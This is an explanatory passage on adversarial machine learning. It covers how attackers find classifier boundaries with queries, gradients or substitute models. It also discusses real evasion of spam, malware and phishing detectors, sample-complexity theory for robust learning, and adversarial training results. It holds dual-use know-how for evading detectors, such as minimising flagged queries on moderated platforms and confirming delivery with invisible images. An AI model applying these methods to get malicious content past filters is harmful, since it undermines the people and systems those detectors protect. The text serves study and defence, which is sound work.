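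The attacker doesn't need to know the best direction, either. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who picks m random directions and searches for the best combination of them. This attacker needs a change only √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one, so searching a random 1% of the directions is enough to find an error at 10 times the minimum distance. Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with Gaussian inputs and a flat boundary through the middle of the data. With 150,528 features, a search restricted to 388 random directions can reverse about 68% of the classifier's positive answers with changes of about 5% of an input's length.

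## How do attackers find the misclassified area, and why do they use it?

An attacker searching for the error region wants an input that stays in its true class but gets the other label. For example, a spam message still has to sell something, and a malicious program still has to do its damage after passing the scanner.

Suppose an insurer sets its prices with the height-and-weight classifier, and a man who is 185 cm tall and weighs 88 kg, with a BMI of 25.7, wants the rate for people who are not overweight. At his height, the learned threshold is 87 kg and the true one is 85.6 kg. If he loses 1.1 kg, he weighs 86.9 kg and gets the cheaper rate, although he is still overweight with a BMI of 25.4. To stop being overweight, he would have to lose more than 2.4 kg.

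He needs no access to the insurer's computers or training data, because he only steps on the scale like every other customer. The trick also keeps working, because the classifier gives the same answer to the same measurements until someone retrains it. He can use it again next year and tell friends of his height what weight to aim for. The insurer is unlikely to notice, because it measured the classifier's accuracy on a test set before he came, and his visit doesn't change that figure. His record looks like that of any other customer the classifier didn't flag, and the mistake shows only if someone calculates his BMI.

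Attackers usually know the correct label. The man can look up the definition of BMI, and a spammer knows that the message is spam. To find the misclassified area, they only have to find the learned boundary.

### Finding the boundary with queries

Suppose the insurer has a web form that takes a height and a weight and returns only "overweight" or "not overweight". The man enters his own height and tries weights between 40 and 120 kg. The form passes 80 kg and flags 100 kg, so the threshold is between them. It flags 90 and passes 85. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after 10 queries the range is 80/2¹⁰, or 0.08 kg. He now knows the threshold is between 86.95 and 87.03 kg.

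Because two points determine a straight line, an attacker who repeats the search at 150 cm and at 200 cm can use 20 queries to find the learned threshold to within 0.1 kg at every height in between. He has to know or guess that the boundary is straight, since a curved one would require searches at more heights. Choosing the queries is still a great advantage, because someone who learned a threshold from randomly drawn people would need about 500 of them for an average error of 0.08 kg, by the formula 80/(2n) from the one-feature example.

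Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extended this kind of search to linear classifiers with any number of features. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and has a price for altering each feature. The cost of submitting an input x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the input the attacker would ideally like to submit, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name from an advertisement would cost more than deleting most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest input that the classifier passes and doesn't need a map of the whole boundary.

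For numerical features, the attacker starts by changing the flagged input into the unflagged one, one feature at a time. When the classifier's answer flips, the feature just changed must affect it. A binary search along that feature finds a point almost on the boundary. The attacker then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer again, which reveals the features' relative weights. The best attack changes only the feature with the most effect relative to the penalty for changing it. Lowd and Meek proved that this method brings the penalty as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

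The insurer's classifier uses the boundary weight = height − 98, so an extra centimetre of height offsets an extra kilogram of weight. If wearing thick soles is easier for the man than dieting, he can use them to add 1.1 cm to his measured height. The learned threshold is 88.1 kg at 186.1 cm, so the classifier passes him at his present weight, although the recorded figures still give a BMI of 25.4.

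Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. But an attacker doesn't need to know this to find a good message. The attacker starts with a message that the filter passes and undoes its differences from the ideal spam message one by one, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still passes the result. When no such step is left, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changed words, provided that all word changes count equally.

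Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In the setting that took the most queries, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and changed a median of 23 words. In the setting that took the fewest, with 1,000 random words and the other filter, the medians were 9,000 queries and 12 words. Over half of the successful runs changed at most 17% more words than the minimum possible. The search could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words in the body of the message didn't change the filter's classification.

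Each of those queries represents a test message to an account behind the filter. The simulated attacker always learned the result, but real spammers have to find out whether a message arrived. According to the technology site 150sec, one way is to put an invisible image in every test message. When the recipient opens the message, the mail program fetches the image from the spammer's server, so the spammer learns that the message reached the inbox.

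A neural network's boundary is curved, so knowing it at a few points doesn't reveal the rest. Attacks that see only the network's labels therefore work locally. They start from an input that already gets a wrong label and halve the straight path between it and the original until they reach the boundary. Around that boundary point they try n small random steps and estimate the best direction from the answers:

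estimated direction = (1/n) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

Here x is the boundary point, uᵢ is a random direction and δ is a small length. φ is +1 if the altered input gets a wrong label and −1 if it keeps the original one, so the average leans towards directions that produce a wrong label and away from the others. The attack moves in the estimated direction, uses binary search to find a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack to use only labels needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

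### What a flagged query costs

In the man's search at 185 cm, the form flagged five of the ten weights he tried. That costs him nothing on an anonymous web form. On a social network that removes forbidden images, every flagged upload may lead to a warning or a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replace the plain count of queries with

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

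where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag. They counted both kinds for four attacks on a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, treating the original label of each photograph as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the change down to a fixed size.

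| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) applies this to the social network X. An account can post up to 2,400 times a day, but X suspends it after about 5 to 10 violations. If X flags half of the queries, the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts.

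An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when only a few eggs may break. The man could start at 40 kg and go up in steps of 0.1 kg until the form flags him. This takes about 470 queries but raises only one flag. If he can accept two flags, he can take larger steps until the form flags him, then return to the last unflagged weight and go up from there in steps of 0.1 kg. With well-chosen larger steps, 40 queries are always enough for the whole 80 kg range.

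Salmani and colleagues set the step size by how much larger the attacker's penalty is for a flagged query than for an unflagged one. If the penalty is c times as large, their search divides the remaining range in the ratio 1 to c, with the short part on the safe side. For c = 10, the man's first query would be at 47.3 kg. For c = 1, the method is ordinary halving, and as c grows it turns into the slow climb from below. At c = 1,000, ordinary halving incurs about 2.5 times the total penalty of their search.

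Flagged queries are harder to reduce when the attacker is estimating a direction. A slow climb locates the boundary precisely with one flag, but a flagged random step reveals only that one point is on the wrong side for the attacker. When Debenedetti and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while the number of unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Salmani and colleagues move the random steps slightly into the unflagged side and give the rarer flagged answers more weight. In some settings, their methods cut the total cost or the size of the change by up to 40%.

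These improvements may still not be enough against a defender who monitors queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, points out that even a few hundred flagged queries give defenders ample warning. Published work had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks did worse when *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested them on commercial cloud services.

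One reason is that a real service may not give clear answers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's defences against spam, which check for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the content. A user whose post disappears usually can't tell which check removed it, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Halving depends on every answer being right. If an unrelated check had blocked the man's first query, at 80 kg, he would have used the other nine queries to look for the threshold below 80 kg.

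### Following the gradient of a known model

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can search it at home, without sending the owner a single query. The usual tool is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature on the classifier's score. The insurer's classifier can be written as

score = weight − height + 98

and it flags anyone whose score is above zero. The man's score is 88 − 185 + 98 = 1. Each kilogram he loses lowers it by 1, and so does each centimetre he gains. On the plot, the shortest way across the boundary is to become half a kilogram lighter and half a centimetre taller, a distance of 0.71. Since he can't grow, he has to lose the whole kilogram.

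In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, but the network's own training method already calculates such quantities efficiently. A single calculation gives the effect of all 150,528 values in an image, which would take a vast number of queries to measure one at a time. The simplest attack, the fast gradient method, takes one step:

x* = x + ε × ∇J(x, y) / ‖∇J(x, y)‖

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and J is the loss, which rises as the classifier's answer gets further from y. ∇J is the gradient of the loss. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, and ε sets the length of the step. One long step can miss if the boundary bends, so stronger attacks take many short steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, notes that such methods run automatically,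 so an attacker can produce adversarial examples in large numbers.

Owners rarely release their classifiers, but Google published Magika, a small neural network that Gmail used when checking attachments for malware. Scanning every file with every detector would be too slow, so Magika first guesses the file type, and the file goes to a scanner for that type. Gmail was running the same version that Google had published. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) followed Magika's gradient and could make it misjudge the type of a malicious file in 90% of cases by changing only 13 bytes. The file then went to a scanner for a different type, bypassing the far more sophisticated scanner that would have recognised it.

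The researchers worked with Gmail's staff and sent malware only to themselves. Google has since deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### Practising on a substitute

When the classifier is secret, an attacker can train a substitute for the same task, use its gradients to find adversarial examples, and submit them to the target. The substitute's training data may come from public sources or from the target's answers to queries. The attack transfers if an input that fools the substitute also fools the target.

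Suppose the man knows the six people in the training set but doesn't know that the insurer used the widest-margin rule. He fits the line weight = 0.875 × height − 75.8, which also classifies all six correctly. At 185 cm, his line puts the threshold at 86.1 kg. He slims to 86.0 kg and passes, because the insurer's threshold is 87 kg. His BMI is 25.1, so passing him is still an error. Using his own line means he has to lose an extra 0.9 kg, but he doesn't need to query the insurer's classifier.

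His friend, who is 175 cm tall, is less lucky. At that height, the substitute's threshold is 77.3 kg and the insurer's is 77.0 kg, so the friend slims to 77.2 kg and the classifier flags him. At 76.9 kg, he would have passed with a BMI of 25.1. An attacker who relies on a substitute should therefore go past its boundary by at least the distance between the two models' boundaries, but not past the true boundary.

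In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They trained three kinds of model (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network) to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, to detect Android malware. They started at each test input and moved in a straight line until each model's answer changed, once towards an adversarial example, once towards the nearest input of another class and once towards a random input. In most cases, the models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. For example, in the direction of the nearest input of another class, the logistic regression boundary for the digits was about 4 units from the input, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary.

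For two neural networks, the gap between the boundaries in the adversarial direction averaged 0.32. An input had to move 1.64 to cross the first boundary, so a small overshoot was usually enough to cross the second. Tramèr and colleagues then trained the target on attacked inputs with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. The gap grew to 0.63, but their attacks could still easily cross it because they changed inputs by up to 5. The gaps were much larger when attacks started from the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how they had built it.

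They also found that the shared errors extended in many directions rather than being isolated points. Changing a typical digit in any of about 44 mutually perpendicular directions fooled one network, and about 25 of these directions also fooled a second. Random combinations of the shared directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. But attacks don't always transfer between models. On a modified set of digits, attacks designed for a linear model failed against a quadratic one, although both models were easy to attack directly.

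Later work suggests that transfer is less dependable for an attacker who knows little about the target. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites experiments in which attacks succeeded every time with full knowledge of the model and at most 33% of the time with realistic, imperfect knowledge. The Gmail case fits this pattern. The original attack worked so well because the "substitute" was an exact copy, and the hardened version depends partly on details that Google keeps secret. Tramèr and colleagues trained their models on the same data, which brings the boundaries closer together than an outsider could expect.

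With a substitute, attackers can search for the misclassified area while sending almost no queries to the target. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, note that a transfer attack needs only one query to the target, but plenty of reliable data to train the substitute. They expect defenders who test their own models to prefer queries, which they can send freely, and attackers who fear detection to prefer substitutes.

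### What an altered input must still do

The searches described so far treat an input as a list of numbers that the attacker can change freely. Real inputs must still work after they are changed, and a malicious program that no longer runs is useless even if the detector classifies it as harmless. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* explains that if a detector classifies programs by measured features, a gradient can show which features to change, but the attacker must then build a working file that has those features. For some combinations of features, no such file may exist.

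Altered malware, however, doesn't have to look right to a person the way an altered photograph does, because nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as good an attack as one with 10 if it still does its damage. They counted the changed bytes anyway, because needing only a few shows how fragile the classifier is.

Entries in a table of data have to agree with each other. Itzhakev and colleagues use BMI as an example. If the insurer's form also recorded the man's BMI, he couldn't change the weight from 88 to 86.9 kg and leave the BMI at 25.7, because anyone who checked the arithmetic would get 25.4. Some entries, such as a date of birth, can't change at all. Others depend on facts the attacker doesn't know. An employee's performance rating, for instance, may combine colleagues' opinions, finished projects and overtime.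 Itzhakev and colleagues handle these dependencies by training a model to predict each dependent entry from the others, and correcting that entry whenever the attack changes something it depends on.

Systems that watch a network for intruders are another difficult case. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), their features are closely correlated, and outsiders normally can't query the systems or see their gradients. The paper describes simple blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks on these systems.

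### What attackers have done in practice

Spammers were exploiting learned boundaries before researchers had a theory of such attacks. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described senders who added unrelated words, sentences or whole paragraphs typical of legitimate email so that the filter would score the message as harmless overall.

The same trick worked on the antivirus product Cylance in 2019. According to Raff and colleagues, the product had a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product and added text from it to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. This was possible because antivirus companies sell their products to anyone, so an attacker can get a copy of the classifier. In another case, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter using information about its classifications that the filter left in the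 emails it processed. Attacks that fooled the copy also fooled the original, though other parts of Proofpoint's system were unaffected.

In both cases the people who found the weakness reported it to the company, and Raff and colleagues don't count either as a confirmed criminal attack. They do describe a fraud in China, where criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated images or videos of a person, to fool a tax office's facial recognition system. The criminals obtained $77 million with false invoices. They presented the system with fake faces rather than making tiny changes to a correctly classified image.

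To study attackers' methods, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then obtained data from a company that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, its classifier examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 or so were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

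The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. In 25 the attackers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred its logo, and in 20 they had cropped the image. Some pages had no logo or company name. Phishers have used such methods against text-reading software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the attackers chose these changes, since an educated guess and a calculated change can look the same. Their sample also contains only pages that the classifier was uncertain about, so it leaves out any that were classified as harmless with high confidence.

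In a 2021 contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two people used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. The person in third place used nearly twice as many queries but finished by day 12. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the resources an attack takes when the main one is the attacker's own time.

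More recent evidence is similar, though thin. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of very few cases in which real adversaries had used gradients to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* says in 2026 that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it takes this from earlier work by Apruzzese and others and doesn't report a new search.

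### Whether attackers need small changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected that research on tiny changes may be studying the wrong threat if real attackers blur logos and invent faces. Most papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a particular input and may alter it only slightly, but Gilmer and colleagues found few real situations in which both limits apply. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers who want to see the fight don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A spammer often doesn't care which message gets through, as long as it sells the product.

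Being able to choose the starting point makes a great difference in the weight example. The man of 185 cm has to lose 1.1 kg because he can only send himself. Someone who wanted to get any overweight person past the classifier could send a man of 200 cm and 101 kg, who has a BMI of 25.3 and passes without losing any weight. The error-region risk doesn't matter to such an attacker, because one known error is enough.

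Apruzzese and colleagues share much of this criticism but note that Gilmer and colleagues wrote mostly about images and papers from before 2018. Their survey suggests that research had changed little by 2021. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% reported experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions.

Nasr and colleagues offer the Gmail attack as a counterexample. Disguising malware by hand from a specialised scanner is laborious, and the standard gradient method was easier in this case. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against paying for robust models now, expect such cases to become more common because attacking the classifier will eventually take the least effort as companies close the simpler ways in. They already see a high risk for governments, banks and companies whose models end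 up inside other companies' products.

The objection also concerns only the size of the change. An attacker who makes a large change still needs the classifier to misclassify the result, and large changes can lead to regions where the training data are sparsest. Most of the uncertain phishing pages were unlike anything the classifier had learned from. The same is true of the adult of 130 cm and 38 kg, whom the insurer's classifier flags only because its line continues into a range where it had no examples.

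## How much more data would remove the error?

In the one-feature weight task, a training set of n people gives an average error rate of 1/(2n), so 50 people bring the rate down to 1%. The number of training examples needed to reach a given error is called the sample complexity. No amount of training data would bring a straight line through the height-and-weight data to an error of 0.1%, because no straight line gets below about 0.5%. The sample complexity under attack can be far higher than in ordinary use, or no higher, depending on the data, the family of classifiers and what counts as a successful attack.

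### Ten thousand weak clues

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated both numbers for an artificial problem. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and every input has d features. Each feature is its class average plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and its average in class −1 is the negative of its average in class +1. The learning procedure has to estimate these averages from labelled examples.

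Suppose there are 10,000 features, every average is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. A single feature then points to the correct class only 57% of the time, but all 10,000 together are much more reliable, and one labelled example is enough to combine them. The procedure uses the example's features as its estimate of the averages, reversing the signs if the example belongs to class −1. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the corresponding estimate and adds up the products. For an input from class +1, the total is 10,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it is positive 99.7% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example gives an error of at most 1% with high probability, provided that σ is no more than a constant times the fourth root of d.

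Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.25, a small amount compared with the noise of 6. The estimate from one example is mostly noise, and its entries have an average size of 4.9 instead of 1. The attacker pushes each feature against the sign of its entry, which lowers the total by about 12,100, more than the 10,000 it started with. The classifier is now wrong about 72% of inputs, so always answering "+1" would be more accurate. Training on more examples would average out the noise in the estimate.

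| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error under attack, reach 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 10% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |

A classifier that used the true averages would lose only 2,500 of its 10,000 and almost never be wrong, so the weakness comes from having too few examples, not from the problem itself.

Five examples are still very few, but the requirement grows with the number of features. For a reach of ε per feature, up to 0.25, Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging the examples keeps the error under attack to 1% if their number n is at least

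n = C ε² √d

where C is a constant. For very small reaches, below a quarter of d^(−1/4), one example is enough. They also proved that no other method can do much better. If n is less than about ε²√d / log d, again up to a constant, the expected error under attack is practically 50%. This second result covers every learning procedure and every shape of boundary, with unlimited computing time. The two bounds differ only by the logarithm. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, but the theorem leaves the constants open, so it gives a rate of growth and not a number of images to collect.

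The proof of the lower bound assumes that the averages come from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After n examples, the best estimate of these averages is a list of numbers, z. Judging only from the training set, a new input from class +1 is z plus noise, and one from class −1 is −z plus the same kind of noise. The attacker subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both classes then look like the same noise around zero, so no classifier can be right more than half of the time.

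The attacker can do this whenever no entry of z is larger than ε. After a few noisy examples the entries are small, because there is little evidence about any single feature and the estimates stay close to zero. In the problem with 10,000 features and noise of 6, an ε of 0.8 is almost always enough after one example. Someone who knew the true averages could still classify nearly every altered input correctly. The shift depends only on the training examples, so the same shift works against any classifier trained on them.

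### Features that are either on or off

The extra requirement disappears in the second problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, where every feature is either +1 or −1. Class +1 has a fixed pattern of these values, and class −1 has the opposite pattern. Each feature of an input matches the pattern of the input's class with probability slightly above one half.

With 10,000 features and a probability of 58%, one example is again enough for an ordinary error of about 0.5%. The same kind of sum is even more fragile than before. It averages 256 for an input from class +1, and changing every feature by 0.026 cancels that. Knowing the true pattern would raise the average to 1,600, and canceling it would take a change of 0.16 to every feature. Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, which only add up weighted features, need on the order of √d examples here too, up to a logarithmic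 factor, and that no amount of data helps them once an attacker can change each feature by more than a certain amount.

The classifier can solve the problem by rounding each feature before adding them up, to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.9 can turn a 1 into 0.1, but the rounding turns it back into 1. Any change smaller than 1 has no effect, so one training example is still enough under attack.

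The two problems are equally easy in ordinary use, but under attack one needs about √d times as many examples and the other needs no more. A developer therefore can't infer how many examples a robust classifier needs from how many an ordinary one needs. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on training data and robustness and similarly concluded that robust classifiers need more examples, and that how many more depends on the number of features and on the distribution. They add that most of the proofs concern very simple artificial distributions.

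### When the attacker only has to reach an error

Schmidt and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a classifier's answer is correct if it matches the original input's label. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) use the error-region definition, under which the answer must match the altered input's own label. They found problems where the number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with the number of features, although it grows only polynomially when there is no attacker.

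One such problem has Gaussian inputs and a flat true boundary through the middle of the data. Suppose there are m training examples, and two candidate boundaries disagree on a region where a random input falls with probability 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, no training example falls in that region, so the training set can't show which candidate is the true boundary. If the true boundary is the candidate that agrees less with the classifier there, the classifier mislabels at least half of the region, and its error rate is at least 1/(200m).

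An error rate of that size is harmless in ordinary use. The formula for the median distance to the error region shows how low the rate must be under attack. Suppose an attacker can change an input by 5% of its typical length and the defender wants to keep the error-region risk below 50%.

| Number of features | Attacker's reach (standard deviations) | Highest tolerable error rate | Examples needed, at least |
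|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 12,288 | 5.5 | 1 in 67 million | 340,000 |
| 150,528 | 19.4 | 1 in 10⁸³ | 10⁸¹ |

These minimums come from one simple argument, and the true requirement may be higher, as it certainly is in the first row. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, in general, the number is at least 2 to the power of a constant times ρ²d, where ρ is the reach divided by the input's typical length.

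The answer depends on the definition of risk because, as in the weight task, a perfect classifier has no error-region risk but can still fail under the corrupted-instance definition. Bringing the error-region risk close to zero requires an almost exact boundary. Results under the corrupted-instance definition usually compare a classifier with the best one possible, which in this problem is so bad that it's easy to match. With 150,528 features, the median input is 0.67 standard deviations from the true boundary, and an attacker with a reach of 19.4 can move practically any input across it. Diochnos and colleagues mention earlier proofs that polynomially many examples are enough to get close to the best robust classifier, but note that nobody knows how good that classifier is.

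Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, found exponential growth for an even simpler kind of rule, the one from the earlier example with 100 switches, where the answer is "yes" only if every switch in a certain set is on. If the attacker can flip ρ switches, learning such rules takes at least on the order of 2^ρ examples, so each additional flip doubles this lower bound. With a set of 20 switches, a training set needs about a million examples to contain a single "yes", but an attacker who can flip 10 switches can turn a typical input into a "yes".

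Gourdeau also proved that the growth remains exponential even if the learning procedure can ask for the correct labels of inputs near its training examples. For some rules, a stronger kind of help avoids exponential growth. The procedure submits its current classifier, and someone who knows the true rule returns a mistake near a given training example, if one exists. The search for mistakes has to extend as far from the example as the attacker can move an input.

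Both results matter most when altering an input can change its true class, and faint changes to a photograph rarely do. Diochnos and colleagues leave open the sample complexity for images and voices.

### Training on the worst input within reach

The experiments on real images use adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered inputs with their original labels. It looks for the settings w of the classifier that solve

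min over w of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ within reach of x of loss(w, x′, y) ]

The loss is large when the classifier's answer for x′ is far from the label y. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the most damaging version of each training example. The outer part adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on those versions. Training alternates between the two because each adjustment changes which versions are the most damaging. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the training program follows the gradient for several short steps. Schmidt and colleagues used 10 or 20 steps, which makes every round of training require many times more computation.

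With six people and a reach of 3 kg, the line weight = height − 90 classifies all six correctly, so ordinary training might stop there. But its threshold at 160 cm is 70 kg, so an overweight person of 160 cm and 72 kg could lose 2.1 kg and be classified as not overweight. Adversarial training finds this change and moves the line. The line weight = height − 98 is 10 kg away from each of the six at their own heights, so a 3 kg change can't get any of them misclassified. Adversarial training then has nothing left to correct, although this line still mislabels 2.0% of the rectangle. Adversarial training protects the training examples, and it protects new people only to the extent that they resemble those examples.

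### A network that resists attacks only on its training set

Schmidt and colleagues observed the same limitation in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They trained a large network adversarially until it classified practically all of its training images correctly, even under attack. On new photographs, its accuracy under attack was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Without an attack, it was about 87%, so most of the errors appeared only under attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a much smaller network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

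One study measured the effect of dataset size by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. The subsets were nested and had equal numbers of images from every class. For each subset size and each strength of attack in testing, the study used the best result from networks trained against attacks of different strengths. On all three collections, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images under attack than without one. SVHN was large enough to show accuracy leveling off, which happened with far fewer images for ordinary accuracy than for robust accuracy.

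They also tested the rounding step from their on/off problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the results matched the theory. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. Adding a fixed first layer that pushed each pixel towards one or the other greatly reduced the number of images needed. Against an attacker who could change each pixel by a tenth of the full brightness range, this layer alone came close to the best results of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has many intermediate colours, it made no significant difference.

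Experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 show that robust accuracy falls when training images are removed, but they don't show how far it would rise with more than the full 50,000. Schmidt and colleagues suggested only that a shortage of data was part of the difficulty. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified image network can fit its training set under attack and still have a low error on new attacked inputs. This holds if the part of the image that identifies the class is strong enough relative to the noise, and if the largest change the attacker can make is smaller than that signal.

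Record accuracy under attack has risen a great deal since 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A 2018 network trained by the same method as Schmidt's scores 44.04%. The best figure in April 2026 was 73.71%. With an added component, the same network scores 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard attacks but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. Progress seems to have slowed, at least on the leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended networks for this test in July 2026, and none was newer than 2024.

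Making networks robust still lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that the 98 networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best undefended network, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. For the ten most robust, the gap to the best undefended network was 5.9 points.

### Images without labels, and images nobody photographed

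Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, but the two-class problem with 10,000 features suggests that most of the examples needed for robustness could be collected without them. A classifier trained on one labelled example had an ordinary error of 0.3%. It could label four more examples with only about a 1% chance of any mistake, and training on all five would bring the error under attack below 1%.

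Carmon and colleagues applied this idea to photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They labelled additional images with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a network on these and the original images. Their network scores 59.53% on RobustBench. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same network design with and without additional images. The additional images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

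Later work replaced the extra photographs with generated images. An image generator learns from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then produces millions of new images in the same ten classes. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million from a better generator. The record holder, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million and a larger network. The first four rows of the table have the same network design.

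| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated (larger network) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Training methods also improved over these years, so the added images don't account for the whole rise. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) gives an idea of how much they contribute. With its method, a network scores 57.09% when trained without generated images, and a slightly different network scores 67.73% when trained with 20 million of them.

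RobustBench lists the networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, because the generators learned only from CIFAR-10. The gain of about ten points therefore came without new photographs, so the original 50,000 images must have contained information that adversarial training alone did not use.

Adding more data without improving its quality brings smaller and smaller gains. On the network design in the table, a 2021 method with 1 million generated images reached 64.20%, only 1.9 points below the result with 100 million. Using 50 million images from the better generator gave a result 4.6 points above the one with 100 million. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the record holder's own projections level off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images no longer show their original class clearly,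 so people get them wrong too.

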